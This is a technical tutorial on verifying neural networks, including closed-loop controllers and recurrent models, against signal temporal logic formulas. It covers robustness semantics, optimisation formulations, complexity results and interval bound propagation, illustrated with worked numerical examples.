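# Verifying neural networks against signal temporal logic by optimisation

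## What does it mean for a neural network to satisfy a signal temporal logic formula?

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating requirements on quantities that change over time, such as a position, a voltage or the scores a network assigns to words. A formula combines numerical conditions ("the speed is at most 10") with temporal operators ("always", "eventually", "until") that have explicit time limits. Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced STL in 2004 to check simulated signals, and engineers have since applied it to circuits, robots and control systems. Verifying a neural network against an STL formula means proving that the network's behaviour satisfies the formula for every input in a stated set, including untested ones.

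Much of the work on verifying networks concerns a single output, such as whether an image classifier keeps its label when the pixels change slightly. Some requirements concern a whole sequence of steps. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification* (Dathathri, 2020) describes a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in a square room divided into cells. A neural network chooses the robot's velocity at each step. The robot earns a reward for visiting dirty cells, and the run ends if the robot goes too long without visiting a charging cell. A single-output check could prove that the velocity command stays within safe limits from every position, but not that the robot gets back to a charger in time, because a series of individually harmless moves can still leave it stranded. The requirement is that, at every step, the robot must visit a charger within the next few steps.

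### From an input to a trace

An STL formula applies to a trace, which is the finite sequence of values that the network, alone or together with its environment, produces from one input. We write σ for a trace and σₜ for its values at step t. The definition of satisfaction does not depend on the network's inner workings, so we treat any network as a function f that maps an input x to a trace f(x).

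A feed-forward network processes its input in a single pass. Its trace has one step, or several if the output vector lists values for successive times, as a planned path does. A recurrent network produces its outputs one after another, each depending on the earlier ones. In one of Dathathri's examples, a recurrent network takes an image of one to three handwritten digits, classifies them in order and then emits an end marker. Its trace is the sequence of score vectors. The network must emit the end marker no later than it should, even after small changes to the image.

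The robot is a closed loop: a controller and its environment run together, and each step's output affects the next step's input. Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, treat this case. If sₖ is the state at step k, η the controller network and g the model of the system it acts on (the plant), then

sₖ₊₁ = g(sₖ, η(sₖ)).

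The whole trace is a function of the starting state s₀. The plant model can itself be a neural network trained on data, which helps when nobody has equations for the environment.

### The language

The smallest formula is an atom, a condition q(s) ≥ 0 on the values s at one time step, where q is a real-valued function. "The speed v is at most 10" is the atom 10 − v ≥ 0. Authors differ over which functions q they admit. Hashemi and colleagues require linear combinations of the state variables, while Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone (2023), in *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, allow any differentiable function, since their aim is to compute gradients. Larger formulas come from smaller ones, φ and ψ, through these operators:

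- φ ∧ ψ ("and") and φ ∨ ψ ("or") have their usual meaning.
- G[a,b] φ ("always"): φ holds at every step from a to b steps from now.
- F[a,b] φ ("eventually"): φ holds at some step from a to b steps from now.
- φ U[a,b] ψ ("until"): ψ holds at some step from a to b steps from now, and φ holds at every step up to that point.

Many papers write □ for G and ◇ for F. In the bounded-time version of the language, every interval is finite. Formulas without time limits and signals in continuous time need further assumptions.

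Let c stand for "the robot is in a charging cell". For one square cell this takes four atoms joined by "and", one for each side, and a room with several chargers joins the cells by "or". The robot's requirement is then

G[0,T] F[0,3] c.

When operators are nested, the inner operator's window starts at the time step where the outer operator is evaluating it. In G[0,T] F[0,3] c, the inner formula must hold at every step from 0 to T, so from each of those steps the robot must be at a charger within three steps. The window from 0 to 3 contains four steps, which matches Dathathri's robot, whose battery needs a charge every four steps. Swapping the operators gives a different requirement. F[0,T] G[0,3] c means that the robot at some point stays at a charger for four consecutive steps. Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, use this order for a circuit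 in which, after a trigger, a signal x must drop below 1 in absolute value within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. The part after the trigger is F[0,600] G[0,300] (|x| < 1).

The list above has no "not", and the language loses nothing by the omission. Any formula with negations has an equivalent in negation normal form, where "not" stands only directly in front of atoms. To get there, one pushes each negation inwards. "Not (φ and ψ)" becomes "not φ, or not ψ"; "not always φ" becomes "eventually not φ"; "not eventually φ" becomes "always not φ"; two negations in a row cancel. A negated "until" becomes an operator called "release", its mirror image. Suppose someone writes the robot's requirement as "it never happens that the robot spends four steps in a row away from a charger":

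¬F[0,T] G[0,3] ¬c = G[0,T] ¬G[0,3] ¬c = G[0,T] F[0,3] ¬¬c = G[0,T] F[0,3] c.

The negation of an atom q(s) ≥ 0 is the strict inequality −q(s) > 0, which Dathathri replaces with −q(s) − δ ≥ 0 for some small δ > 0. The replacement is slightly stricter, so a proof of the new formula also proves the old one. However, a trace that meets the original condition by less than δ may count as a failure.

A formula about a language model shows why one needs this step. Dathathri wants a network that never produces the same common word twice in a row. For each of the 100 most frequent words i, the formula requires that, at every step, if word i has the highest score, then F[0,1] ¬(word i has the highest score). Word i has the highest score at the present step, so only the next step in the window [0,1] can make the "eventually" true. "If φ then ψ" means "not φ, or ψ". The negation "not (word i scores at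 least as high as every other word)" becomes "some other word j scores higher than word i", which is an "or" over atoms yⱼ − yᵢ − δ ≥ 0, where y is the vector of scores.

A formula's horizon H determines how long a trace must be to evaluate the formula on it. Hashemi and colleagues compute H by working outwards from the atoms, which have horizon 0. A formula joined by "and" or "or" has the larger of its two parts' horizons. G[a,b] φ and F[a,b] φ have horizon b + H(φ), and φ U[a,b] ψ has b plus the larger of H(φ) and H(ψ). The robot formula has horizon T + 3. With T = 10 the horizon is 13, so the trace needs the fourteen values from step 0 to step 13. The circuit example has a horizon of 900 time units after the trigger.

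The time limits in a formula are easy to get wrong by a step or two. Dathathri sets the outer limit in the word-repetition formula to the length of the generated text, ten words. Read literally, the formula then has a horizon of 11 and needs twelve words. Cutting the windows off at the end of the text does not fix this, because the tenth word has no successor that could differ from it, and any text ending in a common word would violate the formula. The outer limit has to stop one step before the last word.

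### The robustness value

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how close a trace came to failing. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, compare two signals that both meet the rule "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". One meets it comfortably, while the other meets it so narrowly that a little noise makes it fail. To distinguish such cases, they replaced true and false with a number. They worked in metric temporal logic, an older relative of STL. Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010), restated the idea for STL and added measures of robustness to shifts in time. Jeannin, Chen and colleagues, in *Towards a Theory of Robust Quantitative Semantics for Signal Temporal Logic*, credit these two works with defining and popularising the modern concept.

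The number is the robustness value, ρ(φ, σ, t), for a formula φ on a trace σ at step t. (It has nothing to do with "robustness" in the sense of a classifier's resistance to adversarial inputs.) Its definition follows the structure of the formula:

| Formula | Robustness value at step t |
|---|---|
| q(s) ≥ 0 | q(σₜ) |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, σ, t) and ρ(ψ, σ, t) |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, σ, t) and ρ(ψ, σ, t) |
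| G[a,b] φ | the minimum of ρ(φ, σ, t′) over t′ from t+a to t+b |
| F[a,b] φ | the maximum of ρ(φ, σ, t′) over t′ from t+a to t+b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | the maximum, over t′ from t+a to t+b, of min( ρ(ψ, σ, t′), the minimum of ρ(φ, σ, t″) over t″ from t to t′ ) |

"And" takes a minimum because a conjunction is only as secure as its weaker half, and "always" does the same because it is a conjunction over time steps. "Or" and "eventually" take a maximum because they need only one success. "Until" uses both operations. For each candidate time t′, the inner minimum is the smallest value among ψ at t′ and φ at the time steps leading up to it, and the outer maximum is the largest of these minima.

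The following example, a four-step trace of a robot moving along a corridor, can be computed by hand. The charger occupies every position up to 1, so "at the charger" is the atom 1 − p ≥ 0, where p is the robot's position. The battery level b ranges from 0 to 1, and "the battery is not low" is the atom b − 0.2 ≥ 0.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position p | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
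| Charger atom, 1 − p | 0.6 | −1.0 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Battery b | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Battery atom, b − 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The formula G[0,2] F[0,1] (1 − p ≥ 0) holds if, for each of steps 0, 1 and 2, the robot is at the charger at that step or the next. Its horizon is 3, so the trace is just long enough. The inner "eventually" has the value max(0.6, −1.0) = 0.6 at step 0, max(−1.0, 0.3) = 0.3 at step 1 and max(0.3, −0.5) = 0.3 at step 2. The outer "always" takes the smallest of these, so ρ = 0.3 and the trace satisfies the formula. If the robot had stopped at position 1.2 in step 2, just short of the charger, the charger atom there would be −0.2, the three inner values would be 0.6, −0.2 and −0.2, and ρ would be −0.2, so the trace would violate the formula.

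An example of "until" is (b − 0.2 ≥ 0) U[1,3] (1 − p ≥ 0), which means that the robot reaches the charger between steps 1 and 3 and the battery does not run low before then. The value for each candidate time t′ is the smaller of the charger margin at t′ and the lowest battery margin so far. This gives min(−1.0, 0.4) = −1.0 for t′ = 1, min(0.3, 0.1) = 0.1 for t′ = 2, and −0.5 for t′ = 3. The largest of these values is 0.1.

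Papers define "until" differently, and the choice can change whether a trace satisfies a formula. Dathathri's definition, used here, requires φ to hold up to and including the arrival step t′, while Hashemi and colleagues leave that step out. On the trace above, their definition would give 0.3 instead of 0.1, so the formula is satisfied either way. But if the battery stood at 0.15 on arrival, Dathathri's definition would give −0.05 and theirs would still give 0.3. *GradSTL* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) requires φ to hold only from the start of the window, so with the interval [1,3] the battery level at step 0 would not count. Comparing two verifiers on the same formula therefore requires first checking how each defines "until".

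The size of ρ has a meaning as well as its sign. Donzé and Maler restate a result of Fainekos and Pappas that if every atom's value changes by less than |ρ| at every step, the truth of the formula does not change. In the first example, the robot's position could be off by anything less than 0.3 at each step and the formula's truth would stay the same. This guarantee depends on the units of the atoms. The "until" example compares a margin in battery charge with a margin in distance, and measuring the battery in per cent would raise ρ from 0.1 to 0.3 without any change in behaviour. Rescaling an atom by a positive factor never changes the sign of ρ, so it does not affect verification, but comparing robustness values for different formulas reveals little about which requirement is closer to failing.

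The value ρ can also understate how far a signal could move without violating the formula. Fainekos and Pappas consider a signal that stays at 0 and must always lie in at least one of two overlapping intervals, (−1, 2) and (−2, 1). The intervals together cover (−2, 2), so the signal could move by nearly 2 in either direction. Yet ρ is max(1, 1) = 1, because the rule for "or" measures the distance to the edge of each interval separately. ρ also doesn't fully capture timing. Donzé and Maler point out that a signal that is positive for most of a window and one that spikes briefly just before the deadline can have the same value for "eventually", since only the peak counts.

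### What a value of zero proves

A trace satisfies the formula if ρ is positive and violates it if ρ is negative. The sources all agree on this, but they differ on ρ = 0. Dathathri treats ρ ≥ 0 as equivalent to satisfaction, Hashemi and colleagues require ρ > 0, and Chevallier and colleagues hold that ρ = 0 does not settle whether the trace satisfies the formula.

The disagreement arises from the difference between strict and non-strict inequalities. Suppose q(s) = 0. The atom q(s) ≥ 0 is true and its negation is false, but both have robustness value 0, since minus zero is zero, so ρ alone is not enough to tell them apart. Fainekos and Pappas make the same point geometrically, noting that a point on the boundary of a region has distance zero from the region whether or not the region includes its boundary. Donzé and Maler counted zero as satisfied and stated that the sign of ρ always matches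 the truth value, which fails only when ρ is zero. The later theorem in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, 2013) covers only nonzero values.

Dathathri's convention is nevertheless correct in his setting. His formulas are in negation normal form with only non-strict atoms, and the small δ is used to rewrite negated atoms as non-strict ones, so no negations remain. A minimum of finitely many numbers is at least zero exactly when all of them are, and a maximum is at least zero exactly when at least one of them is. Working up from the atoms, it follows that ρ ≥ 0 exactly when the trace satisfies the formula. If all the atoms are strict instead, the same argument shows that the trace satisfies the formula exactly when ρ > 0.

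This can matter in practice when scores tie. In the captioning example, each atom compares the end marker's score with another symbol's score, and a tie makes the atom true. Whether the network then emits the end marker depends on how the software breaks ties. Requiring a small positive margin rules out ties.

### One trace, many traces, all traces

A network satisfies a formula φ on an input set S if ρ(φ, f(x), 0) ≥ 0 for every x in S. For the cleaning robot, S consists of small squares of starting positions around the centres of the cells, so it contains infinitely many inputs. Verification must cover all of them, unlike two easier activities that use the same formulas.

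Monitoring evaluates the formula on one recorded trace, so it needs no model of the system. It is also fast, since the algorithm of Donzé and colleagues takes time proportional to the length of the signal. Testing repeats this for many sampled inputs. Both can expose faults, but Maler and Ničković describe monitoring as incomplete because it doesn't guarantee full correctness, though they consider it effective at catching faults. Even if a thousand starting positions give positive values, the formula could still be violated from a position between them.

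Robustness values narrow that gap somewhat. If a trace has ρ = 0.3, and one can show that every starting state within some distance leads to a trace that stays within 0.2 of it (measured in the atoms' values), then one simulation is enough to prove that the formula holds for all those starting states. Fainekos and Pappas describe this argument. Bounding how far traces spread is difficult, and for a neural network it is itself a verification problem. Without such a bound, proving that the formula holds requires reasoning about the smallest robustness value over all of S.

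A verifier is sound if it never declares a formula verified when some input violates it. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the formula or finds a violation. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Completeness takes more computing time. Hashemi and colleagues obtain both when the plant and the controller are built from linear maps and ReLUs (the activation function max(z, 0), which makes a network piecewise linear), because all possible outputs of such networks can be computed exactly. Some authors also use "sound" in a different sense, to describe a robustness value whose sign agrees with the truth of the formula.

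Most verifiers give up completeness and work with a relaxation, an easier problem that allows every behaviour of the original and possibly more. If the relaxation contains no violation, neither does the original, but the relaxation may contain violations that the original does not. Suppose that in the corridor example the position at step 2 varies with the input between 0.5 and 0.8, and the other positions stay as they are. The smallest value of ρ for the charging formula is then 0.2, so the formula holds for every input. A relaxation that gives a range from 0.3 to 1.1 includes a robot at 1.1, outside the charger, so it guarantees only that ρ is at least −0.1. No input puts the robot there, but the verifier cannot establish this from the relaxation, so it should return "unknown".

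## How does the check become a minimisation problem?

Robustness values put all traces on one scale, so a verifier does not have to check each input separately. If the trace with the lowest robustness satisfies the formula, so does every other trace.

Verification starts from this statement:

for every x in S, the trace f(x) satisfies φ.

For formulas in negation normal form with non-strict atoms, it is equivalent to

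ρ(φ, f(x), 0) ≥ 0 for every x in S.

Numbers are all at least zero exactly when the smallest of them is. So the task is to solve

minimise ρ(φ, f(x), 0) subject to x ∈ S

and look at the sign of the answer. Dathathri describes this as finding the input whose outputs violate the formula most strongly. If the formula holds, the minimiser is the input that comes closest to a violation.

If S is infinite, there may be no smallest robustness value. There is one if ρ varies continuously with x and S is closed and bounded, as when S contains all images within a fixed distance of a given image. Otherwise the greatest lower bound (the infimum) replaces the minimum, and the equivalence still holds as long as ρ = 0 counts as satisfaction. It can fail if satisfaction requires ρ > 0. For example, if ρ equalled x and S were all numbers above 0 and up to 1, every trace would have a positive value but the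 infimum would be 0.

S can also be finite. For the language model that must not repeat common words, Dathathri takes S to be a set of 25,779,600 seven-word openings, such as "Our lord yielded and their king left", generated from a template.

### What each result proves

An exact minimum shows whether the specification holds for every input in S. Verifiers often have only a certified lower bound ω on the robustness over S, or the robustness values of a few inputs they have tried.

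| Result | What it proves |
|---|---|
| The minimum is negative | Some input in S violates the formula |
| The minimum is zero or more | Every input in S satisfies the formula |
| ω is zero or more | Every input in S satisfies the formula |
| ω is negative | Nothing, since the true minimum may be higher |
| One input has ρ < 0 | The formula fails on S, and this input is a counterexample |
| Every input tried has ρ ≥ 0 | Nothing about the inputs not tried |

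The value at any single input is an upper bound on the minimum, while a relaxation gives a lower bound. In the corridor example above, the loose relaxation gave a lower bound of −0.1, and the worst input had a value of 0.2. Someone who knew only these two numbers could say that the minimum lies between them, but not whether it is negative.

The usual way to look for a bad input is gradient descent. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard version. The search starts at some x in S, takes a small step in the direction that worsens the result fastest, moves back to the nearest point of S if the step has left it, and repeats. Any violation it finds disproves the specification, but a search that finds none proves nothing, because it may have got stuck. Suppose ρ has two valleys over S, with minimum values of 0.2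 and −0.1. A search that starts in the first valley ends at 0.2 and misses the violation in the second. Qin and colleagues warn that people may then wrongly believe the specification is satisfied, with possibly severe consequences.

### Earlier versions of the formulation

The STL problem grew out of work at DeepMind on simpler specifications. In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) posed verification as a search for the largest violation. Their specifications are linear inequalities cᵀy + d ≤ 0 on a network's output vector y. For an image classifier, cᵀy could be the score of a wrong label minus the score of the right one. They maximise cᵀy + d over S, and if the maximum is below zero, the wrong label scores lower than the right one for every image in S. The exact maximum is hard to find, so they use a Lagrangian relaxation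 to compute an upper bound on it, and the specification holds if that bound is below zero.

A year later, Qin and colleagues replaced the linear expression with a function F(x, y) of the input and the output, as long as F has a convex relaxation that a computer can construct efficiently. This allows specifications about what the outputs mean. One of their networks predicts the next state of a damped pendulum. The pendulum loses energy, so F is the predicted energy minus the present energy and must not be positive. Another specification limits the expected error in the sum computed by a system that reads and adds handwritten digits.

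An STL formula can be written in the same form by setting F = −ρ. Maximising −ρ is the same as minimising ρ, so only the sign changes. A violation is a positive value in the two earlier papers and a negative value in STL. The 2020 paper behind Dathathri's chapter, which shares three authors with both earlier papers, added bounds for recurrent networks and for temporal operators, which traces require.

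### One constraint for every operation

The short statement of the problem hides all the computation inside f and ρ. Many verifiers instead spell it out, with a variable for every intermediate value and a constraint for every operation. Dvijotham and colleagues write a feed-forward network in this way, with two constraints per layer. Starting from h₀ = x, layer l satisfies

zₗ = Wₗhₗ + bₗ and hₗ₊₁ = a(zₗ),

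where Wₗ holds the weights, bₗ the biases and a is the activation function, such as a ReLU. These equations leave no freedom beyond the choice of x, which determines every other variable, so the minimum is the same as before. The benefit is that a verifier can now replace any single awkward constraint with a looser one. The result is a relaxation, and its minimum is a lower bound on the true one.

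In a closed loop, the layer equations recur at every time step and the plant equations join them. With states sₖ, controller outputs uₖ, controller network η, plant model g and horizon H, the problem becomes

minimise r_root subject to

- s₀ ∈ S
- uₖ = η(sₖ) for k = 0, …, H − 1 (each standing for a full set of layer equations)
- sₖ₊₁ = g(sₖ, uₖ) for k = 0, …, H − 1
- one equation for each node of the formula.

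The last line treats the formula as a tree, as Hashemi and colleagues do when they unfold the definition of ρ. Each leaf is an atom at one time step, with the equation r = q(sₜ). Every other node takes the minimum or maximum of the nodes below it, and the value at the root, r_root, is the robustness of the whole formula. For the corridor formula G[0,2] F[0,1] (1 − p ≥ 0), the root is a minimum over three nodes, one for each of steps 0, 1 and 2, and each of these is a maximum over two leaves. The six leaves use only four different atom values because neighbouring windows overlap. In general, a formula with m atoms and a horizon of H needs at most m(H + 1) atom values, however deeply its operators nest.

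For the cleaning robot, the plant equations are short. Dathathri adds the chosen velocity to the robot's position at each step, and moves the robot back inside the room if this would take it through a wall. Most of the problem's size comes from the controller. With T = 10, and so a horizon of 13, the problem contains thirteen copies of the controller's equations. The copies share the same weights, but each has its own variables because the robot is in a different state at each step.

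### Why the network makes the problem hard

The weighted sums are linear equations, which optimisation software handles easily even in large numbers. The activation functions cause the difficulty. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and when a linear objective is minimised over a convex set, any local minimum is also a global minimum. The graph of a ReLU is not convex. It contains the points (−1, 0) and (1, 1) but not their midpoint (0, 0.5), because max(0, 0) = 0. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Arnon and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, makes the general point that treating the network as a constraint makes the optimisation problem non-convex.

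One can remove the non-convexity by splitting each ReLU into its two cases, z ≥ 0 with output z and z ≤ 0 with output 0. Within each combination of cases, the network is a linear function. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations, and complexity theory suggests that no method avoids this kind of growth on every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input to a ReLU network meets given linear constraints while its output meets others. An NP-complete problem has no algorithm that is fast on every instance unless P = NP.

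Their argument turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which is known to be NP-complete, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or not-b or c", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a small piece of network computes this clause as

1 − max(0, 1 − (a + (1 − b) + c)).

If all three parts are false, the bracketed sum is 0 and the result is 0. If one or more are true, the sum is at least 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the result is 1. A final node adds up the results for all n clauses. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input of zeros and ones makes that node equal n, so a method that always answered such questions about networks quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

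*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired two gaps in the original proof by Katz and colleagues. The first arose because network inputs are real numbers, so the construction has to rule out values between 0 and 1, such as 0.5. Katz and colleagues required max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and a small number ε, but x = 0.5 gives 0, which passes. Requiring the sum to equal ε works, because x = 0 and x = 1 are the only values from 0 to 1 that satisfy it. The second gap concerned membership in NP, which requires every "yes" answer to have a short proof. Katz and colleagues offered the input itself as the proof without showing that it can always be written briefly. Sälzer and Lange instead used the list of ReLU cases, from which linear programming can find the input in polynomial time.

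Their repair also shows that the difficulty depends on the number of ReLUs. If that number stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however many inputs and linear nodes the network has. Without such a limit, it is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

The question Katz and colleagues studied doesn't involve time, so it corresponds to an STL formula with horizon 0, and the same hardness result applies to even the simplest formulas. A closed loop also multiplies the number of ReLUs by the number of steps. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks in the Reluplex paper had 300 ReLUs each, so a controller of that size running for the robot's thirteen steps would contribute 3,900.

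These results concern the worst case. In their 2017 experiments, Katz and colleagues found that their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs, which shrank the search by a factor of ten or more. If S is small enough that no ReLU changes case within it, the network is linear on S and the difficulty disappears.

### Which operators split

The formula adds nested minima and maxima on top of the network, and the two behave differently under minimisation. Suppose a formula is the "and" of two parts with robustness values a(x) and b(x). Then

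minₓ min(a(x), b(x)) = min( minₓ a(x), minₓ b(x) ),

since both sides pick out the smallest number among all the values of a and b. The verifier can solve the two problems separately and lose nothing. Dvijotham and colleagues use this when a specification consists of several linear inequalities, and it works just as well for "always". The robot's formula G[0,10] F[0,3] c splits into eleven problems, one for each step t from 0 to 10, which ask whether the robot reaches a charger between steps t and t + 3. The early problems are also smaller. The one for t = 0 needs three copies of the controller, and only the last needs all thirteen.

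For "or" and "eventually" there is only an inequality:

minₓ max(a(x), b(x)) ≥ max( minₓ a(x), minₓ b(x) ).

For every input x, max(a(x), b(x)) is at least a(x), which is at least the minimum of a. The same holds for b, so the larger of the two minima is a valid lower bound on max(a(x), b(x)). This bound can be lower than the true minimum of max(a(x), b(x)), because a and b may reach their minima at different inputs.

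A two-step example shows how large the gap can be. The input x ranges over [−1, 1], and the network outputs y₀ = x + 0.5 at step 0 and y₁ = 0.5 − x at step 1. The formula is F[0,1] (y ≥ 0), "eventually y ≥ 0 within steps 0 to 1", so its robustness value is the larger of the two outputs.

| x | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₀ = x + 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| y₁ = 0.5 − x | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
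| ρ = max(y₀, y₁) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Here ρ = 0.5 + |x|, so the exact minimum is 0.5, at x = 0, and the formula holds for every input. If each output is minimised separately, y₀ falls to −0.5 at x = −1 and y₁ falls to −0.5 at x = 1. The larger of these minima is −0.5, which doesn't prove that the formula holds. No single input makes both outputs negative, but this is lost when the minima are combined without the inputs that produced them. The network has no ReLUs, so the gap between −0.5 and the exact minimum of 0.5 comes entirely from the formula. If the formula were G[0,1] (y ≥ 0), ρ would be 0.5 − |x|, with a minimum of −0.5 at both ends of the input range, and the separate minima would give the correct answer.

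A solver can handle a maximum without difficulty if it keeps both outputs in one problem. It can minimise a new variable r subject to r ≥ x + 0.5, r ≥ 0.5 − x and −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. At the minimum, r equals the larger output. Adding the first two inequalities gives 2r ≥ 1, so r ≥ 0.5, which proves the formula.

The same trick fails for a minimum. The condition that r is at least the smaller of a and b means "r ≥ a or r ≥ b", and a solver has to choose between the two. Splitting the problem removes this choice if the minimum is at the top of the formula, but not if it is underneath a maximum, as in F[0,10] G[0,3] c (four consecutive steps at a charger). A run that violates this formula must be away from the chargers at least once in each of eleven four-step windows. That makes 4¹¹ combinations, or about 4.2 million, although many are redundant because the windows overlap. "Until" also has minima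 inside a maximum.

### Synthesis maximises instead

Much of the literature on STL and optimisation is about controller synthesis, a different task in which an engineer looks for control inputs that make a system satisfy a formula. Kurtz and Lin (2022), in *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables*, write this problem in nearly the same form as the closed-loop problem above. The dynamics appear as constraints, sₖ₊₁ = Asₖ + Buₖ, but no equation ties uₖ to a network, so the solver can choose it. The starting state is fixed, and the solver maximises ρ, possibly balancing it against another objective such as low energy use.

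Maximising reverses the roles of the operators. The objective now pushes r up, so r ≤ a and r ≤ b together express "and" exactly, while "or" requires choosing which of the two constraints to enforce. Kurtz and Lin therefore use binary variables (0 or 1) for "or", "eventually" and "until", and none for "and" or "always".

| | Verification (minimise ρ) | Synthesis (maximise ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| "And", "always" | Splits into separate problems; needs a choice if kept in one | Does not split; ordinary constraints are enough |
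| "Or", "eventually" | Does not split; ordinary constraints are enough | Splits into separate problems; needs a choice if kept in one |

Since ρ(¬φ) = −ρ(φ), the input that minimises ρ(φ) also maximises ρ(¬φ). Looking for a violation of φ is thus a synthesis problem for ¬φ, and pushing the negation inwards turns every "and" into an "or". The hardness of synthesis also carries over to verification. Kurtz and Lin, who work with linear systems, note that STL synthesis is NP-hard. A complicated formula can therefore make verification hard even when the network adds no difficulty.

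Synthesis methods do not carry over to verification so easily, because synthesis needs only one success. Bahari Kordabad, Mamduhi and Soudjani (2026), in *Integer-Free Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic via Ranked Implicants*, list the combinations of atoms that would be enough to satisfy the formula, rank them by how promising they look, and try them in order until one works. For eight robots that had to register at charging stations and then reach goals without colliding, this method took 134.5 seconds. A general solver with binary variables found a plan in only one of ten runs, each with a limit of 10,000 seconds. A verifier could use such a ranking to find a violation sooner. To prove that there is none, it would have to rule out every combination, so the order would make no difference.

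Designing a network controller combines the two tasks, since the designer wants parameters that make the worst case as good as possible. Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2020), in *Worst-case Satisfaction of STL Specifications Using Feedforward Neural Network Controllers*, state this as a max–min problem, where the outer problem maximises over the network's parameters and the inner one minimises over the starting states. On models of a vehicle and a quadrotor, their method took less than half the training time of a baseline. They treat the inner minimisation as a search for violations, which gives an upper bound on the worst case, but certifying the finished controller would require a lower bound.

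## How do interval bounds give a quick lower bound on the minimum?

Interval bound propagation replaces each number in the verification problem with a range. It starts from lower and upper limits for every input and calculates limits for every later quantity, in the order the network computes them. Dathathri takes the ranges through four stages: the inputs, the network's outputs at each time step, the atoms and the formula. The last stage gives the certified lower bound ω.

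Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, credit the basic rules of interval arithmetic to work by Moore in 1966. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, set out the version for image classifiers that Dathathri extends. They cite Mirman and colleagues among those who had sent boxes through a network before them. Their contribution was to show how well the simplest such method could work if training took it into account.

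### From input limits to output limits

If S contains all images within ε of a given image, the limits for each pixel are its value in that image minus ε and plus ε. For the robot, a small square of starting positions gives limits on two coordinates. A set with a separate range for each number is called a box.

Most layers apply an affine map z = Wv + b and then an activation function to each entry of z. Gowal and colleagues describe the box for v by its midpoint μ and its radius r, which is half the box's width in each dimension. The box for z then has

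midpoint Wμ + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is W without the minus signs of its entries. A weight of −3 spreads the output as much as a weight of 3, because v can move in either direction. Common activation functions such as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease, so applying the function to the two limits of z gives the two limits of the result.

Suppose v₁ lies between 0 and 1, v₂ lies between 1 and 3, and z = 2v₁ − v₂ + 1. The midpoint of z is 2(0.5) − 2 + 1 = 0 and its radius is 2(0.5) + 1(1) = 2. So z lies between −2 and 2, and ReLU(z) lies between 0 and 2. The inputs (v₁, v₂) = (0, 3) and (1, 1) reach the lower and upper ends of both intervals, so neither interval can be narrower.

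The box that leaves one layer enters the next. If the box entering an operation contains every value that can occur there, the box leaving it contains every value the operation can produce, and repeating this argument layer by layer shows that the final box contains every possible output of the network. *TorchLean* (2026), a formalisation of neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, uses this implication as its invariant. Its checker recomputes each operation's box from the boxes that feed into it.

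The argument assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. A lower limit that is rounded up, even slightly, may no longer be valid. The standard remedy is outward rounding, which rounds lower limits down and upper limits up. Xie and Alanwar compute their bounds in ordinary double precision and then recheck most of their certificates with outward rounding.

### Gates

Two of Dathathri's examples, the digit reader and the language model, use a gated recurrent unit (GRU). A GRU and the related long short-term memory (LSTM) carry a state from step to step and multiply parts of it by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the state to keep. A product of two varying quantities is not affine, so it needs its own rule.

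Suppose a gate g lies between gₗ and gᵤ, and a state value s lies between sₗ and sᵤ. For a fixed g, the product gs is linear in s, so its smallest value is at one end of the range of s. The same holds with g and s exchanged. The smallest product is therefore at one of the four corners:

min(gₗsₗ, gₗsᵤ, gᵤsₗ, gᵤsᵤ),

and the largest product is the maximum of the same four numbers. If g lies between 0.2 and 0.9 and s between −1 and 2, the corners are −0.2, 0.4, −0.9 and 1.8, so the product lies between −0.9 and 1.8.

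In Dathathri's general rule, a node adds up ordinary weighted terms, weighted products and a constant. The lower limit for the node is the sum of the affine rule's lower limit, the smallest corner of each weighted product and the constant. The weight has to multiply the corners before one picks the smallest, since a negative weight turns the largest product into the smallest. (The bounds as printed in the thesis leave out the constant, which both limits need.)

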